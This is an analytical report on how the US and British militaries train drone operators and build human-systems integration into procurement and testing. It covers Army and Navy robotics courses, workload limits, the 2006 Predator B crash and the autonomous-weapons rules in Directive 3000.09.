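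Failures can be harder for operators to recognise when they supervise a drone than when they steer it. A pilot who is steering notices quickly when the aircraft stops responding, but a drone that an enemy has sent false satellite-navigation signals may follow a neat route to the wrong place while every number on the supervisor's screen looks normal. Trainees therefore need habits that do not depend on the software, such as comparing a river in the video with the map.

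Operators also have to plan for a lost link, when a drone can no longer receive orders. A remotely steered aircraft can follow a fairly simple fallback, such as circling or flying home, but a more autonomous one may be able to continue its mission. Someone has to decide before launch which it should do and under what conditions. A route home that was safe at take-off may cross friendly artillery fire an hour later, so the operator has to keep updating the plan while the link still works. The operator must also know whom to warn when the link fails and how to find out what the drone did once contact returns.

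### Practising for rare failures

Operators encounter too few failures on real missions to learn from them. If a particular fault occurs once in 2,000 flying hours and an operator supervises 500 hours a year, the operator will see it about once every four years, with a 78 percent chance of not seeing it in any given year. With six such faults, the operator would face one roughly every eight months, but it would usually be different from the last.

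A simulator can produce the same fault ten times in a day, in different weather and at different stages of a mission, without risking an aircraft. Trainees also need to repeat the practice over time, because skills fade without use. Some sessions should contain no fault, because a trainee who expects one every time will watch the screen more closely than an operator on a quiet shift. It is uncertain how much such practice helps, since none of the experiments in Onnasch's meta-analysis included it.

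Simulation suits unmanned aircraft well because their operators already see the flight through a screen. A sergeant quoted in the 2011 roadmap said it was hard to tell the Shadow simulator from actual flight, and another said simulation made up most of the flight training. Even a realistic simulator reproduces only the faults its designers have thought of, so it cannot fully prepare operators for failure. It also goes out of date when the drone's software changes.

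RAND advised against making new combat simulators a priority. DefenceTalk's *Building Toward an Unmanned Aircraft System Training Strategy* reproduces RAND's reasons, which included tight budgets, the state of simulator technology and the relatively low cost of live training. RAND wanted units to train at their home bases first and then practise with other services at the major training centres. This advice seems to conflict with the 2010 audit's call for better simulators, but the right choice depends on the aircraft. An instructor can jam a cheap quadcopter on a range and let it crash, but a Reaper is too expensive to risk that way.

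### The US Army in 2026

The supply of small drones has again outpaced the training of operators. By September 2026 the US Army had enough one-way attack drones to equip every squad but still had a gap in training soldiers to fly them, according to Colonel Gregory Merkl, the officer in charge of the effort. Halldale Group's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* reports that units had accepted 12,080 drones from the first round of a Pentagon programme called Drone Dominance. The programme began in 2025 and had set fiscal 2026 as the deadline for equipping every squad.

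Some officers had doubted that squads should have drones at all. Seck (2025), in *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*, reported that the Army was finding a limit to how many unmanned systems its units could handle. A squad is small, and a soldier flying a drone is not available for its other work. More training could make that soldier a better pilot, but the squad would still be one person short for its other tasks.

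The Army now trains people to several different depths:

| Course or job | Students | Length | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation | New infantry and armour soldiers | 10 hours | What small drones can do, mostly through simulators |
| Leaders' pilot course | Lieutenants to majors, and senior sergeants | 3 weeks | Leading units that have robotic systems |
| 15X drone specialist | Recruits and soldiers changing jobs | 15 weeks | Assembling, repairing and flying many types of drone |
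| Special operations integrators' course | Soldiers from any specialty | 18 weeks | Designing, building, adapting and maintaining robotic systems |
| 390A robotics technician | Warrant officers in special operations | 19 weeks | Coding, building and networking robots, and advising commanders on them |

The ten-hour course is for soldiers who will encounter drones but may never specialise in them. DefenseScoop's *As the Pentagon goes full-tilt on small UAS* quotes the Army centre that runs it as saying the goal is "not to turn every soldier into a certified pilot". The simulators also help instructors identify trainees who could be considered for a formal drone course. Another Army base teaches engineers, military police and specialists in chemical and nuclear defence. A spokesperson there said drones can carry food, ammunition and spare parts as well as weapons.

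Full-time operators come from the 15X course at Fort Huachuca, which has not had difficulty finding volunteers. The course had produced 250 graduates by the end of August 2026, and the brigade commander in charge, Colonel Michael Gourgues, expected 770 by the end of the year. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, reports that about 30 soldiers graduate each week, which would be just enough to reach that total.

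Because the Army has bought many types of drone instead of one, Gourgues compared the job to being handed 30 different weapons and having to shoot all of them. Instructors adjust the course for every class and teach soldiers to fly by day and night, in woods and desert, and against an opposing force. The course emphasizes large, long-range drones, but students also learn to fly small ones and may later join infantry units. The 770 specialists will therefore only partly close the gap that Merkl described. Most squads will still depend on soldiers with a short introduction and whatever practice their units can arrange.

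#### Integrators and robotics technicians

Army special operations forces train the people who operate robots separately from those who adapt them. According to *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026), one course teaches operators to pilot, deploy and maintain robots, while an 18-week course teaches "integrators" to take a system apart and rebuild it for a problem that standard equipment cannot solve. Integrators study topics including networking, sensor processing, machine learning and the behaviour of radio signals. Their course ends with a two-week exercise against live opponents who choose their own tactics. The first class graduated in May 2026.

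The 390A technician is a separate career specialty, and its first ten warrant officers graduated on 2 October 2026. Warrant officers are technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* that screeners selected them through interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of coding, software and robotics. The graduates will advise commanders at brigade and group level, where the programme's designer, Chief Warrant Officer Michael Updike, had found that staffs did not understand how to fit robots into an operation.

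The Army decided against adding robotics duties to an existing job. A Special Forces team already has to master many skills, and a senior warrant officer said robotics could not be "an additional hat" for one of its members. According to *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026), students must build drones from scratch that navigate without satellite positioning or radio. Someone still has to understand how such a drone's software will behave when it flies without human control.

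Ten technicians are too few to fill this gap across the Army, and at least one of them is staying to teach the next class. General Christopher LaNeve, one of the Army's most senior officers, said the service was "scaling this across the Army", but a spokesman told Lawrence only that the pilot programme might expand and that it remained within special operations for now.

Commanders need their own training to use this advice. The 2011 planners said that commanders must learn to use drones and to train with them. The three-week course in the table comes closest to meeting that need. Its director said in the U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* that she wanted to train leaders who were about to return to units likely to have robots.

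### The Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force

The Navy created a career for enlisted robotics experts before the Army did. The U.S. Navy's *Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* (2024) makes these sailors responsible for operating and maintaining robotic systems close to the fighting, and for expertise in subjects such as computer vision and mission autonomy. DVIDS's *Where Robots Dare* explains that they work on unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, surface vessels and submersibles. A sailor who can work with all four would be useful on a ship with little room for specialists, but would have a lot to learn.

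The Navy created a career for robotics sailors before it had a dedicated school to train them. New robotics sailors were to begin at the school for electronics technicians and then take a course on their particular vehicle, while the Navy prepared a dedicated school for fiscal 2026. A U.S. Navy career chart lists about nine months of initial training, including ten weeks of recruit training, but lists the length of the robotics school as undecided. Defense Media Activity's *Pioneers of the Future* (2025) shows a group of sailors who spent six weeks at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Academy learning to assemble, operate and maintain robots and plan their missions.

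After training, a typical robotics sailor spends four years in a unit as both operator and maintainer, and may then teach during a three-year posting ashore. A recruit who started when the U.S. Navy created the specialty in February 2024 would finish that first tour at about the end of 2028. Until then, most experienced instructors will have to be sailors who transferred from other jobs. The Navy's original fact sheet said there would be no matching career for officers, so a robotics sailor may have to persuade a commander who has never worked in the field.

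In September 2026 the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, announced a centre that will both train sailors and test autonomous technology (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*). Combining the two could let trainees see a system's weaknesses early and let developers see which controls confuse ordinary sailors.

The Marine Corps has added drone training to existing courses for infantry and officers. DefenseScoop reports that in late 2025 new infantry officers began learning about first-person-view drones, which the pilot flies through live video. All new officers learn to use small drones for reconnaissance and strikes. Enlisted infantry learn what the drones can and cannot do, and practise hiding from and reacting to enemy drones.

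The Air Force offers full careers to Reaper pilots and sensor operators, but its new training for other airmen is much more limited. Since July 2025, recruits have learned during basic training how to protect an air base against drones, but not how to fly them. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, welcomed the services' early training but told DefenseScoop that the main question was how much time and experience new troops were getting.

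### The comparison with Ukraine

Ukrainian drone crews have years of practice against an enemy that jams their signals, and American units have now trained against those crews. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz discusses reports that US units did badly against Ukrainian drone units in a 2026 exercise in Germany. The piece also covers news that the Army would phase out a specialised drone unit. Horowitz argues that the Army needs to adopt drones quickly and on a larger scale.

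The result cannot show how much of the difference came from training, because the Ukrainians also had combat experience and may have had better equipment or tactics. Merkl drew a narrower lesson from Saber Junction, an exercise in Germany where American soldiers trained with Ukrainian and NATO forces. He thought soldiers should learn to deal with signal interference as routinely as they read a map. A ten-hour introduction leaves little time for that much practice.

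The war has also produced a technology that might reduce the need for skilled pilots. With automated terminal guidance, the operator picks a target in the video and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the link. This replaces some of the hardest manual flying, so beginners should benefit most. To test this, a force would have to compare novices and experienced pilots, each with and without the software. If guided drones hit more often only because the best crews receive them first, the force can't use the higher hit rate to judge how long a beginner needs to train.

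Terminal guidance also helps only the drones that get near a target. If a unit launches 100 drones, for example, and loses 40 to jamming, poor routes and faults on the way, terminal guidance can help at most 60.

| | Hits if 40 drones are lost on the way | Hits if better planning cuts the losses to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to the end, half of the remaining drones hit | 30 | 40 |
| Software steers at the end, 80 percent of the remaining drones hit | 48 | 64 |

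The software adds more hits than planning does, which supports the view that autonomy can make up for limited flying skill. But planning also adds more hits when the software is available, 16 instead of ten. A force that shortened the whole course because it had terminal guidance could lose part of the benefit if it cut the lessons on routes, radio signals and preparing the aircraft.

### Less skill or different skill

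The case that autonomy reduces the skill operators need is strongest for steering. Operators of the Army's Gray Eagle, for example, don't need the manual flying skills of an Air Force crew, because software does most of the flying. If software can also guide a small attack drone to its target, a squad may be able to use one after a short course. Such short training would help a force in a long war replace lost operators quickly.

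An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that soldiers need different skills as software takes over navigation and target recognition. They have to supervise the software, check its recommendations and manage networks of machines. The article concludes that soldiers' flying ability is no longer the limiting factor. The head of Special Forces training similarly said that autonomy on the battlefield demands more than drone pilots and mechanics (Tucker, 2026, *The real job of the Army's new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*).

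The new courses support this second view, but not as strongly as their length suggests. They last 15 to 19 weeks partly because the Army buys many different drones, which suppliers keep changing. Soldiers spend much of that time learning to repair, code and adapt equipment, which the Army would need less of if it settled on a few reliable models. The courses also reflect what the services believe operators need. The Army cannot yet compare brigades with and without robotics technicians because it has only just started sending the technicians to units.

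A soldier who launches a one-way drone may need less training than before, while the unit needs a few experts who can plan the mission, assess the software and make repairs. Average training per operator could then fall even as the most demanding jobs became harder to fill. A planner who looked only at the average might close flying courses that supply future experts.

The first experts learned much of their trade before the new courses existed. One of the first 390A graduates had nearly two decades of experience with drones, and a sergeant on the integrators' course had ten years. Their successors may lack that background, a loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about. The services can delay that loss by having future supervisors fly manually early in their careers and regularly afterward, even once the software flies better than they do. This takes flying hours and instructors, which the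 services have often lacked.

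## Human-systems integration in buying and testing

Removing a confusing control before the service buys the equipment is usually cheaper than training operators to work around it. In the United States, this is a job for human-systems integration (HSI). Under the Pentagon's 2022 instruction, the programme manager, who runs a purchase, must plan for the people who will use the system. The Pentagon's main acquisition directive requires this planning to begin early in the programme.

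### A workload limit on its way through a purchase

Suppose the Army wants one soldier to supervise four scout drones. Its HSI specialists know from simulator studies that performance drops when people are busy more than 70 percent of the time, so they propose that figure as a limit. They also want the soldier to notice a drone in trouble within 20 seconds in nine cases out of ten.

The workload limit first has to get into the requirement, the document that states what the force needs. A phrase such as "workload shall be acceptable" is of little use because no test could prove that a company had failed to meet it. The *HSI Requirements Guide* provides sample wording from approved programmes for the specialists who help draft these documents. But the senior officers who approve the requirement may give up the limit for longer range or a lower price.

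The next step is to write HSI into the contract. *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), from the engineering standards body SAE International, lists what a contractor should do for HSI from design to disposal. It numbers each obligation so that a buyer can choose the ones that suit the programme's phase and complexity. This tailoring is reasonable, since a hand-launched drone needs less analysis than a bomber. But it also lets a hurried manager legitimately drop the workload study, and the contractor has to do only what the contract requires.

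Engineers then present the design for review, when they can estimate workload but not yet measure it. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every three minutes, four drones take up 120 of the 180 seconds, or 67 percent. If the soldier also has to spend 20 seconds on the radio, the total is 78 percent. The design fails at this stage, when a software change may be enough to fix it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) requires programmes to identify and manage HSI risks throughout a system's life. However, the responsible engineer works for the programme manager. The programme's engineering plan must cover HSI and other specialist subjects, but the official who approves the plan can waive that part.

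The same instruction calls for "frequent and iterative end user validation" of a system's features and usability. In a user trial, soldiers might find problems missing from the estimate, such as a map that loads slowly or two icons that look alike. A trial with ordinary soldiers is more informative than one with the company's own pilots.

Operational testing comes later, with typical crews on realistic missions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees it for major programmes and reports to Congress. Testers judge whether a system is effective and whether it is "suitable", which covers human factors, training, manpower and reliability. By law, a major programme must complete its initial operational test before full-rate production, but it does not have to pass. If the testers find soldiers busy 85 percent of the time, the official who decides on production can still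 approve the drone and promise better training.

The last chance to correct the problem comes when units receive the drone. By then the simplest remedy may be to add a second operator, which removes the saving that justified the purchase and requires the Army to find and train more people. HSI specialists can advise at each of these steps, but only officials who also answer for a programme's cost and schedule can stop it.

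British rules are similar but use the term "human factors integration". The Ministry of Defence sets its policy in JSP 912, and Defence Standard 00-251 provides requirements that buyers can put into contracts. The British approach also treats social and organisational questions separately. This suits unmanned systems, where a difficulty may lie in who is allowed to borrow a drone's camera rather than in the camera's controls. British project teams can tailor their requirements too, so how well the standard protects operators depends on how well the team applies it.

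### Demonstrators that went to war

Many early drones never went through these steps in order. The Predator began in 1994 as an "advanced concept technology demonstration", a project that let commanders try promising technology before the Pentagon committed to buying it. It flew over Bosnia in 1995, while it was still a demonstrator. A demonstration can show whether an aircraft is useful, but it is a poor way to learn how many people a service will need to fly it for 20 years, because a small team of enthusiasts can keep even a difficult system working for a few months.

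In 2001 the Pentagon's test director reported that the Predator was neither operationally effective nor suitable. Commanders still used it over Afghanistan that autumn, with good reason, since few other aircraft could watch one place for so long. But the control station had entered service before anyone had settled what its crews needed, so the Air Force had to improve it while the crews were at war.

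#### A lever with two functions

A fault in a control station can lead to a crash, as it did in Arizona on 25 April 2006. A Predator B, the civil version of the Reaper, was patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil aircraft accidents, found that the pilot had accidentally cut off the engine's fuel.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console was used to fly the aircraft. The middle position shut off the fuel on the pilot's console but locked the camera's iris on the camera operator's console, so the camera operator's lever was normally left in the middle.

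During the flight the pilot's console froze, and the pilot transferred control to a second console. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles first, but the pilot did not. As soon as the second console took over, its lever stopped the engine. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not understand why. The aircraft sank too low for the radio link and crashed near Nogales, without injuring anyone.

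The board correctly gave the pilot's failure to follow the checklist as part of the probable cause, but the checklist was a workaround for a design flaw. It relied on a person under pressure to remember that a camera control was about to become a fuel control. The station could have blocked the transfer of control until the levers matched, or kept the fuel flowing until the pilot confirmed a shutdown. An engineer who listed each lever's functions in each mode could have found the problem without a flight.

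The consoles had also frozen repeatedly before the accident, and the board counted these unresolved failures among the contributing factors. Crews therefore already knew about half of the problem, but this did not prevent the crash because nobody had fixed the fault.

### The Defense Science Board's advice on autonomy

The Defense Science Board's 2012 study, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, examined why the armed forces were not getting more out of autonomy. It found that unmanned systems were already valuable in operations, but that autonomy was being held back by poor design, badly coordinated research, and the practice of sending systems to war without the time or money to work out how to use them and train for them.

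The board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. A single level implies that the computer does the same share of the work throughout a mission, although a drone may need close control while it is over a target and almost none on the way home. Levels also encourage developers to aim for a higher number, whether or not it helps the mission. The board preferred to treat every autonomous system as a joint system of people and machines, since people supervise even the most independent machine at some point.

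The board proposed that designers look at a system in three ways instead of using levels. For the Army's four scout drones, they would first ask how the work divides among the soldier at the controls, the section leader and the commander, and then how that division changes from launch to search and contact with an enemy. Finally, they would set out the trade-offs, such as whether the software should find the best route for expected conditions or a good one that still works when conditions change.

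This approach would have exposed a gap in the Army's invented workload limit, which does not account for how much busier the soldier becomes once shooting starts. The drawback is that the three views produce questions rather than a specification. A buyer can simply write "level 3" into a contract, but a proper division of work takes months to agree on and may have to change after the first trial.

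### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has stricter rules for weapons that use autonomy, set out in Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012. The latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in force since 25 January of that year. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, and as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not use a scale of levels.

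Both kinds have to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The armed services have these duties toward the operator:

| Subject | What the services must do | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Make it readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions belong to the person and which to the system. Give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. | How busy an operator may be, and how many weapons one person may supervise |
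| Training | Certify that operators have been trained. Review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can and cannot do when an enemy interferes. | How long the training lasts and how often operators repeat it |
| Testing | Test hardware and software under realistic conditions, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again after changes. | How quickly an operator must notice a failure and stop the weapon |

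The interface rule addresses the kind of confusion that led a Patriot unit to shoot down an American F-18 in 2003. The testing rule applies to every purchasing route. The Department of Defense also counts a weapon as fielded once it is in operational use, even if it is officially a prototype or demonstrator. On paper, these rules prevent armed drones from being sent to war outside the normal testing process, as the Predator was.

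Enforcement is strongest for fully autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. At the second review, they must verify that the interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks. These weapons must still meet the rules on design and testing, but the service that wants the weapon is largely responsible for checking its own compliance.

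In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the rules on interfaces or the separate section on testing. The directive's exclusion of unarmed platforms is a larger gap. A surveillance drone with a badly designed control station falls only under the ordinary HSI process, although someone else may fire based on information its operator supplies.

#### The update due in 2026

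In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Bondar and Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, want the new version to cover software that assigns targets to many weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. The rules on clear interfaces would then plainly apply to the screen from which one operator directs a whole group of weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms, which people already use loosely.

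The deadline passed in early September, and no new text had appeared publicly by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego had objected to the timetable in June. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies. In his letter, Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might trigger an accident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems".

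Congress may put much of the present policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would keep the review process and require that operators be able to monitor the system, intervene and take manual control. Manual control is a weak safeguard if the operator has not practised it. The proposed central record of failures and near misses could do more for operators, because designers would see where crews had struggled before anyone was hurt.

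### Buying vessels before testing the crew's job

The Navy faces the same choice between learning first and buying first. In 2021 it planned to build prototypes of its larger uncrewed vessels and resolve technical problems before buying many of them. In 2022 GAO examined four of these efforts and the information technology behind them, and made seven recommendations, including one for a cost estimate. Such an estimate matters to HSI because it is easy to leave out the cost of the people ashore who monitor and repair an uncrewed vessel.

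A later audit, GAO's *Navy's Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), found organisational problems. It is the public version of a classified report from March 2025. The auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the centres and squadrons that develop the technology. According to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, a 2021 law had led the Navy to put an admiral who already ran the frigate and Littoral Combat Ship programmes in charge of buying autonomous systems, and the auditors advised Congress to let that law lapse.

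The Navy created a dedicated office in December 2025 to bring together 47 separate programmes, as Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026) reports. This could help operators because the office can require common controls across programmes that would otherwise be likely to produce many different ones.

The new office is also buying medium-sized vessels through a "marketplace", in which the developer must deliver a working product without research money from the Navy. This puts more of the risk on the developer, but it gives the Navy less influence over the control station while the design is still easy to change. The Navy also may not see how its sailors cope until the product is nearly finished. It could reduce this problem by making a trial with ordinary sailors a condition of the sale.

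When testing comes late, crews may learn a new vessel's limits during exercises or on its first deployment. In GAO's example, the Navy expects to have more than half of its Columbia-class submarines under contract before it completes the first operational test. The Columbia's crew can notice a fault on board, but the operator of an uncrewed vessel may learn of one only if the designer has provided a sensor and a message for it.

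### A smaller test office and faster purchases

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests to shrink from 94 staff to 46, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant or not required by law. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against opponents who adapt.

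The services have their own test organisations, so testing continues with a smaller central office, but fewer people outside the services can question a test plan. If the Army's trial of four scout drones includes no jamming or radio traffic, the soldier may stay below 70 percent busy, but that result will be accurate only for an easy mission. An independent reviewer is useful mainly for objecting to such a plan before the trial.

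The services can now also buy through routes that avoid parts of the traditional process, including rapid prototyping, urgent purchases and direct orders of commercial products. In a 2025 memo, the Pentagon told them to treat small drones more like ammunition than aircraft. The HSI instruction still exists, but a manager who orders a finished drone from a catalogue has no design review at which to raise a workload estimate. The services then have to rely mainly on the user trial to assess HSI.

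The Pentagon is also centralising control of these programmes. In the summer of 2026 Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). He then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set a four-day deadline for directing the services on robotics careers and an end-of-December deadline for discussing new purchasing powers with Congress. If one headquarters both buys the drones and influences the careers of the people who use them, it will be well placed to notice when crew costs offset a drone's low price, but the memo's milestones do not include assigning anyone to check for this.

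#### The bottlenecks that involve people

More money and simpler rules may not be enough to speed up the U.S. military's adoption of AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as an example to examine eight bottlenecks to adoption. Several of the difficulties involve people. Both fighting units and headquarters lack technically skilled staff, and decades of military superiority have left habits that are hard to change. Using autonomous drones fully would also require new doctrine, unit structures and training.

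Steckler thinks a major war would remove many of the barriers, because political leaders would pay for research and speed up reviews. Some barriers would remain, and integrating large numbers of new systems would be complicated however urgent the need. Sergeants would still need years to gain experience, even if the government ordered factories to work at night.

He wants the Pentagon to take more risks, drop failed projects quickly and reward users who report problems candidly. He also warns that "gutting" its capacity to test could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use the equipment. On this view, careful testing can speed up adoption, since soldiers who have seen a drone malfunction may not use it.

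### What quick fielding finds and what it misses

Supporters of fast purchasing reply that formal analysis is slow and that analysts have to guess how soldiers will use a system. If a company gives soldiers an early version, listens to their complaints and changes the software every few weeks, it may find more faults in a summer than analysts would find in several years. The Predator's history also gives this argument some support, because the aircraft proved valuable in combat even though a formal test had judged it unsuitable.

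Bondar and Mande trace Delta, the software that Ukrainian forces use to manage the battlefield, to a digital map that volunteers drew in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas. Delta grew one application at a time as units asked for help with live video, secure messages and keeping drones out of one another's way. Bondar and Mande contrast this with American projects that begin with a grand concept and take years to reach a user. They advise putting new software into training and exercises from the first day.

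This method is very good at finding awkward controls. An analyst working from drawings might not think of gloves, but if a button is too small for a gloved hand, the first soldiers to use it in winter will complain. The fault appears often, soldiers notice it, and the developer can see at once whether a change has fixed it.

A small user trial will probably miss a rare failure. Suppose a fault occurs once in 2,000 flying hours. A trial of 100 hours has only about a 5 percent chance of revealing it. If the Army then issues 1,000 of the drones and each flies five hours a week, the fault will appear two or three times a week across the force. Quick fielding therefore exposes the fault much sooner than a small test would. But any one squad will see it only about once in eight years, so each case may look like one soldier's mistake unless somebody collects and compares the reports. One-way drones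 make this harder because the evidence is usually lost with them.

Operators also cannot report a problem they never noticed. A supervisor who misses a target because the software gave no alert may finish the mission satisfied with the display. To find such faults, testers need to know what the operator should have seen, so they must place the targets or cause the failures themselves. They can do this quickly in a simulator, without waiting for a full operational test.

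Long-term staffing also gets overlooked. A squad can spare a soldier to fly a drone for a two-week trial, and a company can send engineers to help with repairs, but neither arrangement shows who will do the work after a year of transfers, leave and lost skills. Even in Ukraine, where users have shaped the software for a decade, CSIS finds that a single strike by a drone flown through live video typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and an engineer who prepares the payload.

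The two methods work at different speeds, so a service can use both. If a company replaces a display every month, a year-long study of it is wasted, and soldiers' complaints are a better guide. Staffing estimates do not depend on display details such as icon colour, so the Army could work out how many people it would need to launch, supervise, recharge and repair four scout drones around the clock before it ordered the first one.
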